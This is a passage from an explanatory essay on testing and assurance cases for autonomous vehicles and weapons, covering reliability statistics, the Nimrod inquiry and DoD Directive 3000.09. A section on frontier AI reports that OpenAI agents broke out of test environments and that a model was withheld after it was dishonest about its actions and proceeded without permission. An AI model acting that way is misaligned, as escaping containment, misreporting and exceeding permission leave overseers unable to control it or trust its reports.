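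In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA calculated how long testing to this kind of standard would take. They considered a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before it failed. Ten thousand copies running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure, and one failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate.

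Fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement might seem to shorten the testing. Butler and Finelli tried this on published data from six programs. For one program, the trend implied that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the goal, and that the last would take about 340,000 years of running to appear. Littlewood and Strigini found a milder version of this pattern in test records from a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure less than quadrupled. The bugs that cause frequent failures appear first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less.

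Another shortcut is redundancy. Three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system takes a majority vote. If each version errs once in a million executions and their errors are independent, two or more will err together about three times in a trillion. A system that runs the program every second would then fail about once in 100 million hours. But if the errors are not independent, Butler and Finelli's formula allows anything from no failures to about one in a hundred hours. In an experiment they cite, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous errors than independence would predict, because separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases.

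Testing cannot easily establish that separately written versions of software fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often as independence would predict. A century of testing would still probably produce no joint failure. Two supply trucks with separately written software may be safer than two with the same software, but a commander can't work out how much safer by multiplying their failure rates.

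### Even odds of lasting as long again

Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer should expect of a program that has run for t hours without failing. The answer depends on what the observer believed beforehand. They began with an observer who knows nothing about the program and treats every failure rate as equally plausible.

If the program fails at a rate of λ per hour, its chance of surviving t hours is e^(−λt). After t clean hours, the observer reduces the weight on each rate by that factor, so high rates lose most of their weight. The chance of surviving another s hours is the average of e^(−λs) under the new weights. The area under the curve e^(−λt), taken over all rates from zero upward, is 1/t, so the average is

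[1/(t + s)] ÷ [1/t] = t/(t + s)

Setting s equal to t gives a probability of one half. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure, but only a one-in-ten chance of running for another 9,000. An observer who starts from ignorance must therefore see a billion failure-free hours before expecting a billion more with even odds.

The result assumes an observer who finds a rate between 1,000 and 1,001 failures an hour as plausible as one between zero and one. Littlewood and Strigini admit that this is unrealistic, so they also considered an observer who starts with some expectations about the failure rate. In their example, this observer sees the program run for 1,000 hours without a failure and concludes that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without one. To reach that conclusion, the observer must already have put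 the chance at about 46 percent before the test, so the test supplied little of the confidence.

In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini stood by their earlier argument but denied having set the fixed numerical limit often attributed to them. What testers can show depends on the system and on how much testing they can do. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but the main doubt then became whether the simulator and the program that checks each answer were correct. Littlewood and Strigini saw a choice much like the one Tate would later describe, with the further option of society openly accepting a less stringent requirement, at least at first.

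Civil aviation shows that a system can be safe even if nobody could have demonstrated it beforehand. Strigini (2025), in slides for a workshop on dependable computing, notes that scheduled air travel has been remarkably safe. Less demanding claims can sometimes be demonstrated. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues from work at Britain's defense laboratory that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

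### Adding what the engineers already know

Engineers usually have some grounds for confidence before road tests begin. Bayesian statistics can combine those grounds with test results, but it normally requires a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate, which few assessors could justify. If they choose a prior for convenience, its shape may determine the answer when the tests produce no failures.

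Conservative Bayesian inference requires less of the assessor, who states only what the evidence supports, such as 90 percent confidence that the car meets its design goal. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least favorable result. Xingyu Zhao, Kizito Salako and colleagues (2020) extended the method to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, building on earlier work by Strigini, Littlewood, Peter Bishop and others.

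In their example, the goal is a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and the assessor is 90 percent confident that the car meets it. If the test produces no deaths, the least favorable assumption is that a car that meets the goal only just does so, and a car that misses it is only just worse than a human driver. Such a car is the hardest bad one to catch. The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is good and needs 19 to 1 to reach 95 percent, so the clean miles have to multiply the odds by only about 2.1. The distance required is approximately

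ln(factor by which the odds must grow) ÷ (rate to rule out − goal)

Multiplying the odds by 2.1 takes 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. An assessor with only 10 percent confidence in the design starts at odds of 1 to 9 and has to multiply them by 171, which takes 476 million miles. If the army starts with 90 percent confidence that a supply truck fails less than once in 10,000 runs, the method cuts the number of failure-free runs needed for a 1-in-1,000 claim from 2,995 to about 830.

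That 90 percent is hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple safety subsystem, separate from the learned software, that can stop the car and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. This approach fails if the two parts share a weakness, for example if smoke blocks sensors they both use. Developers may also appeal to their record with earlier systems. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, someone who starts out knowing nothing about a method and sees it succeed in all n projects should give it a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding again. Reaching 90 percent therefore takes eight successes with no failures. Each success must be a similar system that long use has shown to meet its goal, and few developers of autonomous systems are likely to have even one.

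A death on the road severely weakens the argument, because a death would be very surprising if the car were as safe as the assessor believed. Zhao and colleagues considered a test with 43 deaths and a claim that cars are 20 percent safer than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock's method required 5 billion miles to support the claim, but the conservative method required 79 billion, even with 90 percent prior confidence. The 2020 model treated each mile as independent. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites later work by Zhao and others on tests whose results may be correlated.

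### Staging the rare and dangerous cases

Most miles are uneventful, so testers can save time by staging dangerous moments. Suppose children run into the truck's path once in 100,000 miles, and the army wants fewer than one such collision in 100 million miles. The truck can then hit a child in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters. Testers can support that claim if the truck avoids a dummy in all 2,995 staged encounters. Ordinary driving would take about 300 million miles to produce as many encounters.

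Butler and Finelli calculated that a program receiving ten inputs a second would take more than a million years to test to their standard. With this kind of acceleration, a program receiving one input a month would take sixteen days if each test took a tenth of a second. They thought the acceleration was of little use for flight control, where inputs arrive constantly, but it suits a system that has to act only in rare emergencies.

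The saving depends on knowing how often each dangerous scenario occurs. If children run out once in 10,000 miles, ten times as often as assumed, the upper limit that the same 2,995 trials support for the collision rate is also ten times as high. The list of scenarios also has to be complete, because omitting a scenario implicitly gives it a failure rate of zero. The designers of Uber's test car had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so they might well have left that scenario out of their tests too.

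A longer list also requires more trials of each scenario. If testers want 95 percent confidence that all fifty claims are true, they can divide the 5 percent risk of error equally among the claims, which leaves 0.1 percent for each. Each 1-in-1,000 claim then takes 6,905 clean trials instead of 2,995. Zhao, Strigini and colleagues called for firmer statistics in this area in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025).

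### Counting milder events

Injuries and minor crashes are much more common than deaths, so testers can measure their rates sooner. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far vehicles would have to be driven to measure each of the three rates.

| What testers want to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
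| Rate lower than human drivers', if it is really 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

The hundred-car fleet that Kalra and Paddock consider could cover 1.6 million miles in about a month, but showing that its crash rate is 20 percent lower than that of human drivers would take three years. The human crash rate is also uncertain, because people do not report every crash. Kalra and Paddock cite one estimate that 60 percent go unreported.

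To estimate deaths from injury data, testers have to assume that machines and people cause deaths and injuries in similar proportions. Human drivers cause about one death for every 70 reported injuries. An autonomous fleet might halve the number of injuries by avoiding low-speed collisions but occasionally fail to detect a pedestrian while driving at full speed. If it caused one death for every 20 injuries, it would cause about 1.9 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly twice the human rate.

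Disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the software, are more common still, and companies testing in California have to report them. Zhao and colleagues argue that disengagements are a poor measure of safety. A nervous driver takes over when nothing is wrong, and nobody records a danger that both the driver and the car miss. Drivers may also pay less attention as the software improves, so the number of disengagements can fall faster than the danger. A company that regulators judge by this number has a reason to reduce it even in ways that don't make the car safer. Even a genuine downward trend does not show that the latest update improved the software.

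### Why a weapon is harder than a car

Testers can drive a car all day for the cost of fuel and a driver, but military units may fire a given type of autonomous missile only a few times a year in training, and each firing destroys a missile. Showing by firings alone that the missile fails at most 1 time in 100 would take 299 firings without a miss, at 95 percent confidence. Patriot made nine interceptions in nine attempts in 2003. At the same confidence level, that record supports only the claim that it fails on fewer than about 28 percent of ballistic missiles, even if all nine engagements were independent.

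One advantage of rare use is that a weapon fired fifty times in a war has only fifty chances to miss. Armies may also accept a higher failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because the simple, conservative designs that reduce accidents may also make a system more vulnerable to the enemy.

Neither point helps much with attacks on the wrong target, because every friendly aircraft that flies past is a chance to make that mistake. To show that a system like Patriot would misidentify fewer than one friendly aircraft in 10,000 passes, testers would need about 30,000 passes without an error, far more than the Army's prewar tests included. Testers could collect more by letting the weapon track peacetime flights with its launcher disabled and counting its mistakes. This would be a useful proxy, but it assumes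 that the weapon would identify friendly aircraft just as well in wartime, with damaged transponders and an enemy jamming the radar. Armies probably also lack a human benchmark as good as the one Kalra and Paddock took from 3 trillion miles of driving.

Frequent updates make the shortage worse. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much an old version's record can support a new one, using a car that has already driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99 percent sure, it needs about 19 million, and at 80 percent about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original car's 69 million because the assessor had 90 percent confidence in the original design but is only 80 percent sure that the new version is at least as safe.

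The same method gives a rough estimate of how many test firings a missile needs. Suppose the army wants to show a failure rate below 1 in 100 and starts with 90 percent confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000, which would be generous for a new weapon. The original version needs about 75 failure-free firings. Each update then needs about 20 more if the army is 99 percent sure that the update made nothing worse, and about 190 if it is 80 percent sure. If enemy jamming forces a software change every month, the army would have to complete the firings for each update within a month.

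## Assurance cases and sufficient confidence

A fielding authority has to weigh more than test results. A commander who is offered a driverless truck may also receive braking measurements, notes on how the developers trained the software, complaints from soldiers who tried it and a list of known faults. In an assurance case, the developers set out what the commander would have to believe to approve the truck, and which evidence supports each part of that belief. According to Tate, safety and cybersecurity engineers routinely use such cases, and several international standards bodies prefer them for establishing that engineered systems are trustworthy. Engineers usually call a case that deals only with safety a safety case.

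### Claims, arguments and evidence

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for the safety case of an autonomous system with machine-learned parts, working for Dstl, the British defense ministry's science laboratory. They divide a case into claims, arguments and evidence. "The truck stopped for all 300 dummies" is evidence, and "the truck will stop for people" is a claim. The argument is the reason to expect that a truck that stops for dummies will also stop for people. Someone writing a safety case can easily leave this step out because it seems obvious, so Bloomfield and colleagues write it down as a "side claim" that needs its own support. A claim asserted without support becomes an assumption, which a reader can then question.

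A claim such as "the truck is adequately safe" is too vague for any evidence to confirm or refute. The people writing the assurance case have to make it precise, then divide it into pieces they can check directly. For a truck on a closed military base, the top claim might be that for the next six months it will carry stores between the depot and three hangars, in daylight and at no more than 15 kilometers per hour, without exposing anyone to more risk than the commander has agreed to accept. That claim depends on five subclaims.

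| Subclaim | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The truck delivers its loads | Logs of 400 supervised runs on this route | All the runs took place in summer |
| It stays on the route | A separate device cuts the power if the truck crosses the boundary | The hangar walls may block satellite signals |
| It stops before it hits anyone | Braking measurements and detection trials with standing dummies | No trial used a dummy close to the ground |
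| The soldiers use it correctly | Two weeks of work with the base's own drivers | The drivers knew that testers were watching |
| The truck in use matches the truck tested | A software check before each shift | The supplier can change the software remotely |

At 15 kilometers per hour, the truck covers about 4.2 meters a second. If it takes half a second to react and then slows by 2 meters per second every second on wet concrete, it needs about 6.4 meters to stop. In the trials it detected every standing dummy at 12 meters or more, which leaves a comfortable margin, but this argument covers only people who are standing.

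Mechanics at the hangars often kneel or lie beside vehicles, and nobody has measured how far away the truck can be when it detects a person in those positions. The truck will stop in time if it detects a kneeling mechanic at 10 meters, but if it detects him at 5 meters, it will still be moving at nearly 9 kilometers per hour when it reaches him. The top claim covers everyone on the base, so the argument cannot support it without this measurement. Another thousand punctual deliveries would not help, because they are evidence for a different subclaim.

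The developers could run trials with a kneeling dummy, or the commander could keep mechanics off the route while the truck is moving. The second option would narrow the top claim so that it no longer depended on the measurement, but the case would then need evidence that mechanics obey the rule even when late for a job.

Even an assurance case with no gaps leaves some doubt about each subclaim, and these doubts add up. If an assessor is 95 percent sure of each of five subclaims, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 25 percent.

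### Evidence that persuades

The relatives on American Airlines' first returning 737 Max flight gave the public a reason to think that the crew trusted the aircraft, but not that this trust was justified. Two 737 Max aircraft had crashed in roughly 500,000 flights before regulators grounded the type in 2019, so even an unrepaired one would have landed safely about 99.9996 percent of the time. A safe landing was therefore almost equally likely whether or not the repair had worked, and an observation that would be just as likely if a claim were false does not support the claim. Regulators needed to know whether the redesigned flight-control software could still push the nose down after a false sensor reading, as the original software had in both crashes.

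Tate argues that developers must assemble the same facts differently for different audiences. Soldiers working near the truck may rely on it more sensibly if a lamp lights up whenever it has detected them, while a safety board needs the measured detection distances. Watching the truck brake for a general standing in front of it might impress both groups, but it wouldn't show the board whether the truck can detect a kneeling mechanic.

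### How much confidence is enough

A simple formula shows how the confidence an authority needs rises with the stakes. Suppose that fielding the truck brings a benefit B if it is trustworthy and a harm H if it is not, and that leaving it in the depot brings neither. If p is the authority's confidence that the truck is trustworthy, fielding does more good than harm on average when

pB > (1 − p)H, or p > H ÷ (B + H)

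If the harm and the benefit are equally large, any confidence above 50 percent is enough. The threshold rises to 90 percent if the harm would be nine times the benefit, and to 99 percent if it would be 99 times the benefit. The formula is a simplification, since trustworthiness comes in degrees and an authority may have no good basis for choosing p, but it shows why no fixed level of confidence suits every decision.

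Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a short guide from 2021, adds that an authority needs more assurance when a system is used widely and for a long time. If a type of truck injures someone once every 100,000 hours on average, one truck running for 1,000 hours has about a 1 percent chance of injuring someone. A thousand such trucks, each running 2,000 hours a year, would injure about 20 people a year.

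The benefits also grow with the fleet, so the threshold in the formula need not change. A larger fleet does, however, justify spending more on evidence. An extra month of trials costs about the same whether the army plans to buy one truck or a thousand, but a fault they miss does far more damage in a thousand trucks.

Two authorities can read the same case carefully and reach different decisions. A commander whose drivers are dying in ambushes sees a large benefit. A safety official who answers for injuries but gets no credit for the drivers' lives may see a much smaller one and so demand more confidence. They may also disagree about p, for example because one has seen a simulator give misleading results. More trials can narrow the disagreement about p, but they cannot determine how many road injuries are acceptable in exchange for a safer convoy.

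Some authorities judge different claims about the same system. In Tate's example of a self-driving car, the vendor wants to know that the car will make money without too much liability, the buyer that it is worth the price, and the regulator that it complies with the law. A single assurance case may need a separate argument for each.

### What the tools can supply

Tate believes assured autonomous systems are within reach, largely because standards and software for building assurance cases already exist. But that software helps people construct and maintain arguments, and he notes that researchers were still working on methods of producing the evidence.

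One objection is that an assurance case organizes evidence but doesn't create any. Even the best software available could not supply the missing record of how the truck behaves around kneeling mechanics.

Writing an assurance case early leads engineers to collect evidence they would otherwise miss. Tate's 2019 briefing, *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?*, works backward from the properties a case must establish to the arguments, the evidence, the measurements and finally the instruments that take them. To show that the truck stops for a kneeling mechanic, for example, testers need to know the distance at which it first detects him. The truck's software must therefore record the moment of detection, and the developers have to build in the recorder before the trials begin. A team that starts writing its case after the trials may find that nobody kept the data.

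An assurance case helps less when the evidence is out of reach. A developer who writes "kills fewer people per mile than human drivers" into a case still has to cover the hundreds of millions of miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated. Dstl adds that the pieces of evidence fit together less well for autonomous systems. In conventional engineering, a broad requirement breaks down into precise smaller ones, so a test of one part contributes to a claim about the whole. Requirements for autonomous systems are often vague, and the training data partly take the place of a specification. If no requirement mentions kneeling mechanics, for example, a tester has no rule to check, and whether the truck recognizes them depends on what it learned from its training pictures.

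Tate's optimism therefore seems most justified for settings like the closed base, where the list of hazards is short and a few weeks of trials could supply the missing evidence. For a truck that has to cross a battlefield, developers could use the same tools to identify what evidence they lacked, but they might not be able to collect all of it before the war.

### The Nimrod safety case

A worse problem arises when people write a case to justify a decision they have already made. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The contractor BAE Systems and a defense ministry team had written a safety case for the aircraft, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. According to the official inquiry, as quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*, the work took nearly four years,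 cost more than £400,000 and ended in March 2005.

Haddon-Cave (2009), the barrister who led the inquiry, wrote in *The Nimrod Review* that the case was "a lamentable job from start to finish" and missed the key dangers. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years (reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). Because people already assumed the aircraft was safe, writing the case became a matter of filling in forms.

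Thirty years of flying is evidence, but the aircraft changed during that time. In the 1980s the RAF added equipment for refueling in flight, and the inquiry concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed or leaked after refueling and ignited on a hot air duct. The crews' confidence in the aircraft did not protect them, just as confidence would not have protected the relatives on the 737 Max.

The disaster also provides some support for assurance cases. Haddon-Cave concluded that a case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss, though he judged this knowing where the fire had started, which the people who prepared the case did not. He wanted to reform such cases rather than abolish them. He proposed renaming them "risk cases", making them short and easy to understand, and having the people who use the equipment write them.

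### Making a case harder to bend

Defenders of assurance cases usually recommend independent challenge. The Nimrod case had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, but the inquiry found that it had approved BAE's work without reading it properly, so an outsider's signature is not enough. Challengers need time, access to the underlying data and no reason to fear the consequences of finding a fault. Dstl adds that developers should try to make the system misbehave, and that if they find no negative evidence at all, they probably haven't looked hard enough.

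Bloomfield and colleagues would write the doubts into the assurance case. They use the term "defeater" for a reason why a claim might not hold. A film of the truck hitting a kneeling dummy would be a rebutting defeater, because it is a reason to believe the claim is false. The fact that every dummy in the trials was standing is an undercutting defeater, which weakens the support for the claim without showing that it is false. A reviewer can look for more defeaters by writing a counter-case, the strongest available argument that the truck will hit somebody. Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops where defense officials and outside experts looked for defeaters in the group's templates.

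Once a doubt is written into an assurance case, the people preparing the case have to answer it or leave it visibly open. That makes the doubt harder to ignore, but people can still answer it badly. According to the Nimrod inquiry, BAE had left many hazards open or unclassified and did not tell its customer how many there were. People also can't record doubts that nobody has thought of.

It also helps if an assurance case includes its authors' level of confidence, so that the authority can compare it with the level the decision requires. Suppose an assessor would be 95 percent sure that the truck stops for people if the trials were known to be representative, but is only 90 percent sure that they were. With no other grounds for believing that the truck stops, the assessor can claim only about 86 percent confidence. By the formula above, that would justify fielding the truck only if the harm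 from being wrong were less than about six times the benefit from being right.

Such numbers can look more exact than they are. Bloomfield and colleagues call calculating confidence from recorded doubts "very much a research topic". In many situations, they expect assessors to work on the doubts until none seems significant and then describe the result simply as adequate. That conclusion depends on the assessors' judgment, which may be wrong in the way the Nimrod team's was.

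### Defense guidance since Nimrod

The British government's response to the inquiry, announced in December 2009, included a new military aviation authority and changes to how airworthiness is managed (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009). That regulator, the Military Aviation Authority (2025), has since warned in a notice to the organizations it regulates that AI may create safety risks that are "difficult to quantify" in a system's overall safety case. It says it cannot yet prescribe a solution without "architectural mitigation", meaning a design in which other parts of the system limit what a faulty AI component can do. One of Bloomfield and colleagues' templates takes this approach, using a monitor to check the surroundings, the condition of the equipment and the vehicle's behavior. Developers can then base part of the safety argument on the monitor,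 which may be easier to verify than a learned sensor.

The British armed forces' main policy on AI is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), better known as JSP 936. Its cover note says that the ministry must adopt AI quickly while assuring its leaders, its staff, Parliament and the public that it is doing so safely and responsibly. Evidence that satisfies one of these audiences may not satisfy another. *Implementing dependable AI in defence*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, says that project teams must add the risks specific to AI to their broader safety cases, and that the ministry expects suppliers to provide assurance for their products, including where the data came from. A supplier that withheld its training data would therefore leave a gap in the ministry's own case.

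In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), several of whom work in the Pentagon's office for data and AI, propose assurance cases that cover more than safety. Every case starts from the same top claim, that within its defined scope and throughout its life, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk. Developers first plan the case, then assess and improve the system until the responsible people accept the case, and finally keep the case valid while the system is in use.

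The proposal addresses a weakness in how the Pentagon divides its reviews. Cybersecurity testers might check a robot's software for known vulnerabilities while a safety board checks that its mechanical parts are reliable. Both could approve the robot even if an enemy could make it swerve dangerously by putting a specially printed patch in front of its camera, because neither had checked for that kind of attack. A single assurance case covering the whole robot gives reviewers a better chance of noticing the problem. Kapusta and colleagues also expect it to save time, since developers could use one set of test results for several offices.

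The framework leaves the hardest judgments to the developers, who have to set the criteria for acceptance. It defines assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence, but it counts a system as assured once the relevant people have that confidence and have accepted the case. The Nimrod would have met that standard. Tate, by contrast, says explicitly that the confidence must be justified. Kapusta and colleagues also list no step for rejecting the system. Developers keep working until somebody accepts the case, so a program under pressure might reword the case when the truck itself needs fixing.

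### Safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to adopt the same idea. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants will be difficult, because new behavior emerges as models become more capable.

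The proposal came after OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments, so the guidelines focus on preventing harm during training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they do not cover internal or external deployment. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes the review process. Someone who did not write the case looks for weaknesses in it and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders responsible for research and safety then review the case, and each can veto the run. If somebody later discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI has to activate a plan for pausing every affected run.

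The dissenting report resembles Bloomfield and colleagues' counter-case, and the veto lets one convinced skeptic stop a run. But the reviewers and the training team work for the same company, which loses out when training stops. The auditors in the guidelines could provide a check if they have enough access and independence. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi was unsure that the measures would be enough, but thought that fully implementing them would greatly improve on current practice.

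OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model advances from research to internal use and then to outside users. The following month, OpenAI called for rules requiring every leading developer to show that its safeguards were adequate before its models passed agreed levels of capability. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal did not specify the exact threshold or how to pass the check. Until developers agree on both, two companies could submit the same evidence and disagree about whether it was sufficient.

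A precise top claim is also harder to write for a frontier model. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context". The truck's context is three hangars and a depot. A general-purpose model may have millions of users with different aims, so its developers cannot list its uses as the truck's developers can. A training run is an easier context to describe, because the developers control the computers, the network connections and the tasks.

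### Cases and contested decisions

There is little sign that any published assurance case has yet settled a dispute over whether to field an autonomous system. Kapusta and colleagues describe a process without applying it to a particular system, and Bloomfield and colleagues provide templates. When OpenAI withheld its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, it cited internal tests in which the model was sometimes dishonest about its actions and went ahead with tasks without permission. Armies and companies rarely publish complete cases, so unpublished ones may have settled some disputes.

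In 2025, the self-driving truck company Aurora announced that it had completed its safety case for driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston, and began running trucks with nobody in the driver's seat. Within weeks PACCAR, which builds the trucks, asked Aurora to put a person back in the seat because the trucks contained prototype parts. Aurora said the testing and analysis behind its safety case showed that this was unnecessary, but it did as PACCAR asked.

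## What military rules require before fielding

Even with an assurance case, the fielding authority must judge how much confidence is enough. For weapons, military policy and the law of war restrict that judgment. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, lists what officials must establish before they field a weapon that can choose its own targets. Breaking Defense reported in *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) that the directive, which replaced a 2012 version, still did not forbid any kind of autonomous weapon.

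The driverless supply truck needs no approval under the directive, which does not apply to unarmed vehicles. The truck could need approval if the army fits it with a gun turret.

### Which weapons need senior review

The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. One formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but "any tank of this model" is too general.

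Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon unless its intended use is exempt. Whether the turret is exempt depends on what it shoots at and whether a soldier supervises it.

| What the turret does | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fires only at targets a soldier has picked | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Picks and shoots down drones attacking the truck, while a soldier watches and can stop it | No | It is a supervised weapon defending a vehicle against equipment |
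| Picks enemy vehicles and stalls their engines with a microwave beam | No | The beam is non-lethal, fires no projectile and targets equipment |
| Picks and shoots down drones with nobody watching | Yes | No operator can intervene |
| Picks and shoots enemy soldiers, while a soldier watches | Yes | The targets are people |

A turret with several modes needs a review if any of its intended modes needs one. Commanders need approval before using or modifying an exempt weapon in a way that goes beyond its exemption.

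The exemption for supervised defense seems to cover air defenses such as Patriot, which protect bases and troops from sudden attack. It relies on operators being able to step in before a weapon does unacceptable damage. Patriot's fatal errors in 2003 showed that operators who can step in may fail to. Supervision is therefore weak protection unless testers have shown that operators intervene when they should.

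The military service that wants a weapon first judges whether the weapon needs a review. A working group of officials gives advice on request, and the service is supposed to document any exemption. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons, found it unclear who decides that a review is necessary. It knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review as of 2019. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon outside the exemptions, or the services had interpreted them broadly.

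### What the reviewers check

Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development, which begins once engineers have a preliminary design, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. The services cannot avoid the second review by calling a weapon a prototype, because fielding includes any operational use.

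Before development, the reviewers check that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or get input from an operator. The developers also need a test plan, and lawyers must have completed a preliminary review.

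Before a weapon is fielded, its developers must have demonstrated to reviewers that trained operators can understand and control it, and that programmers can correct unintended behavior quickly enough. Someone must be ready to monitor the weapon in use for changes in its surroundings, data or tasks that could make it fail. Lawyers must also have finished their review.

The directive requires reviewers to verify that testing has assessed the weapon's reliability and effectiveness under realistic conditions, including enemy action, to a degree that reflects the harm an attack on the wrong target could do. It sets no failure rate above which they must reject the weapon. It assigns the under secretary for research to oversee research priorities that include "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons, so in 2023 the Pentagon still regarded those thresholds as something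 for researchers to establish.

### Testing before and after fielding

Semi-autonomous and exempt weapons need testing too. The Department of Defense wants "sufficient confidence" that each weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts. Testers have to analyze any unanticipated behavior that emerges, probe the system's cybersecurity and confirm that any AI is robust "according to design requirements." A turret that mistakes a farmer's shovel for a rifle could pass the robustness test if the design requirements didn't include telling the two apart.

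After the initial operational tests, developers must test further changes to confirm that critical safety features still work. Each new "operating state", such as a mode for firing the turret on the move, needs its own tests. A change in how the weapon moves between states may require testers to re-examine the whole system. These rules suit software whose states engineers can list. However, retraining the turret's vision network could change what it classifies as an enemy soldier without changing that list. The general rule would still require "appropriate" testing of the retrained turret, but somebody has to decide how much is appropriate. Testers must use the department's best methods, which may still be too weak to answer that question.

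A modified weapon also needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Moving the turret from a desert to a town would probably qualify. A monthly software change to defeat new jamming is harder to classify. Reviewers could not keep up if every such change counted as substantial, but if none did, the accumulated changes could make the weapon very different from the one they approved.

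### What the urgent-need waiver sets aside

In cases of urgent military need, any official who takes part in the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver. The waiver can set aside the requirement for senior approval and the directive's entire section on the reviews, including both lists of things to verify.

The waiver clause does not mention the sections that require testing and legal review. A weapon that the Pentagon fields under a waiver therefore still needs both, and the military service responsible for it must still watch for changes that require more tests. Pentagon officials also cannot waive the law of war, which binds the United States regardless of its internal policy.

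In practice the waiver weakens these duties, because it removes the senior officials' check that the service has carried them out. A service might give the turret two weeks of trials, call them rigorous and never have to convince those officials. The directive does not define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts or require anyone to review the weapon afterward. The remaining protections are also matters of policy, and because a deputy secretary approved the 2023 directive, a successor could presumably amend it.

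### The overdue update

On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by September 3) and to review it every year.

No new version was publicly known by early December, three months after the deadline. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), a December 2 article about the Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons, does not mention one. The Pentagon may have issued an update quietly, as it did in April with new doctrine on choosing targets, which NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes based on a Bloomberg report. The 2023 version remains the latest public text.

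The presidential memorandum suggests what an update might change. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment," reflecting the argument that delay itself leads to deaths and lost advantage. It also requires testing and AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain "a level of performance" in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. If the Pentagon adopted that definition, developers would need evidence about conditions beyond those for which they seek approval. That could be a harder standard to meet than the present one, though the required level of performance would still be unspecified.

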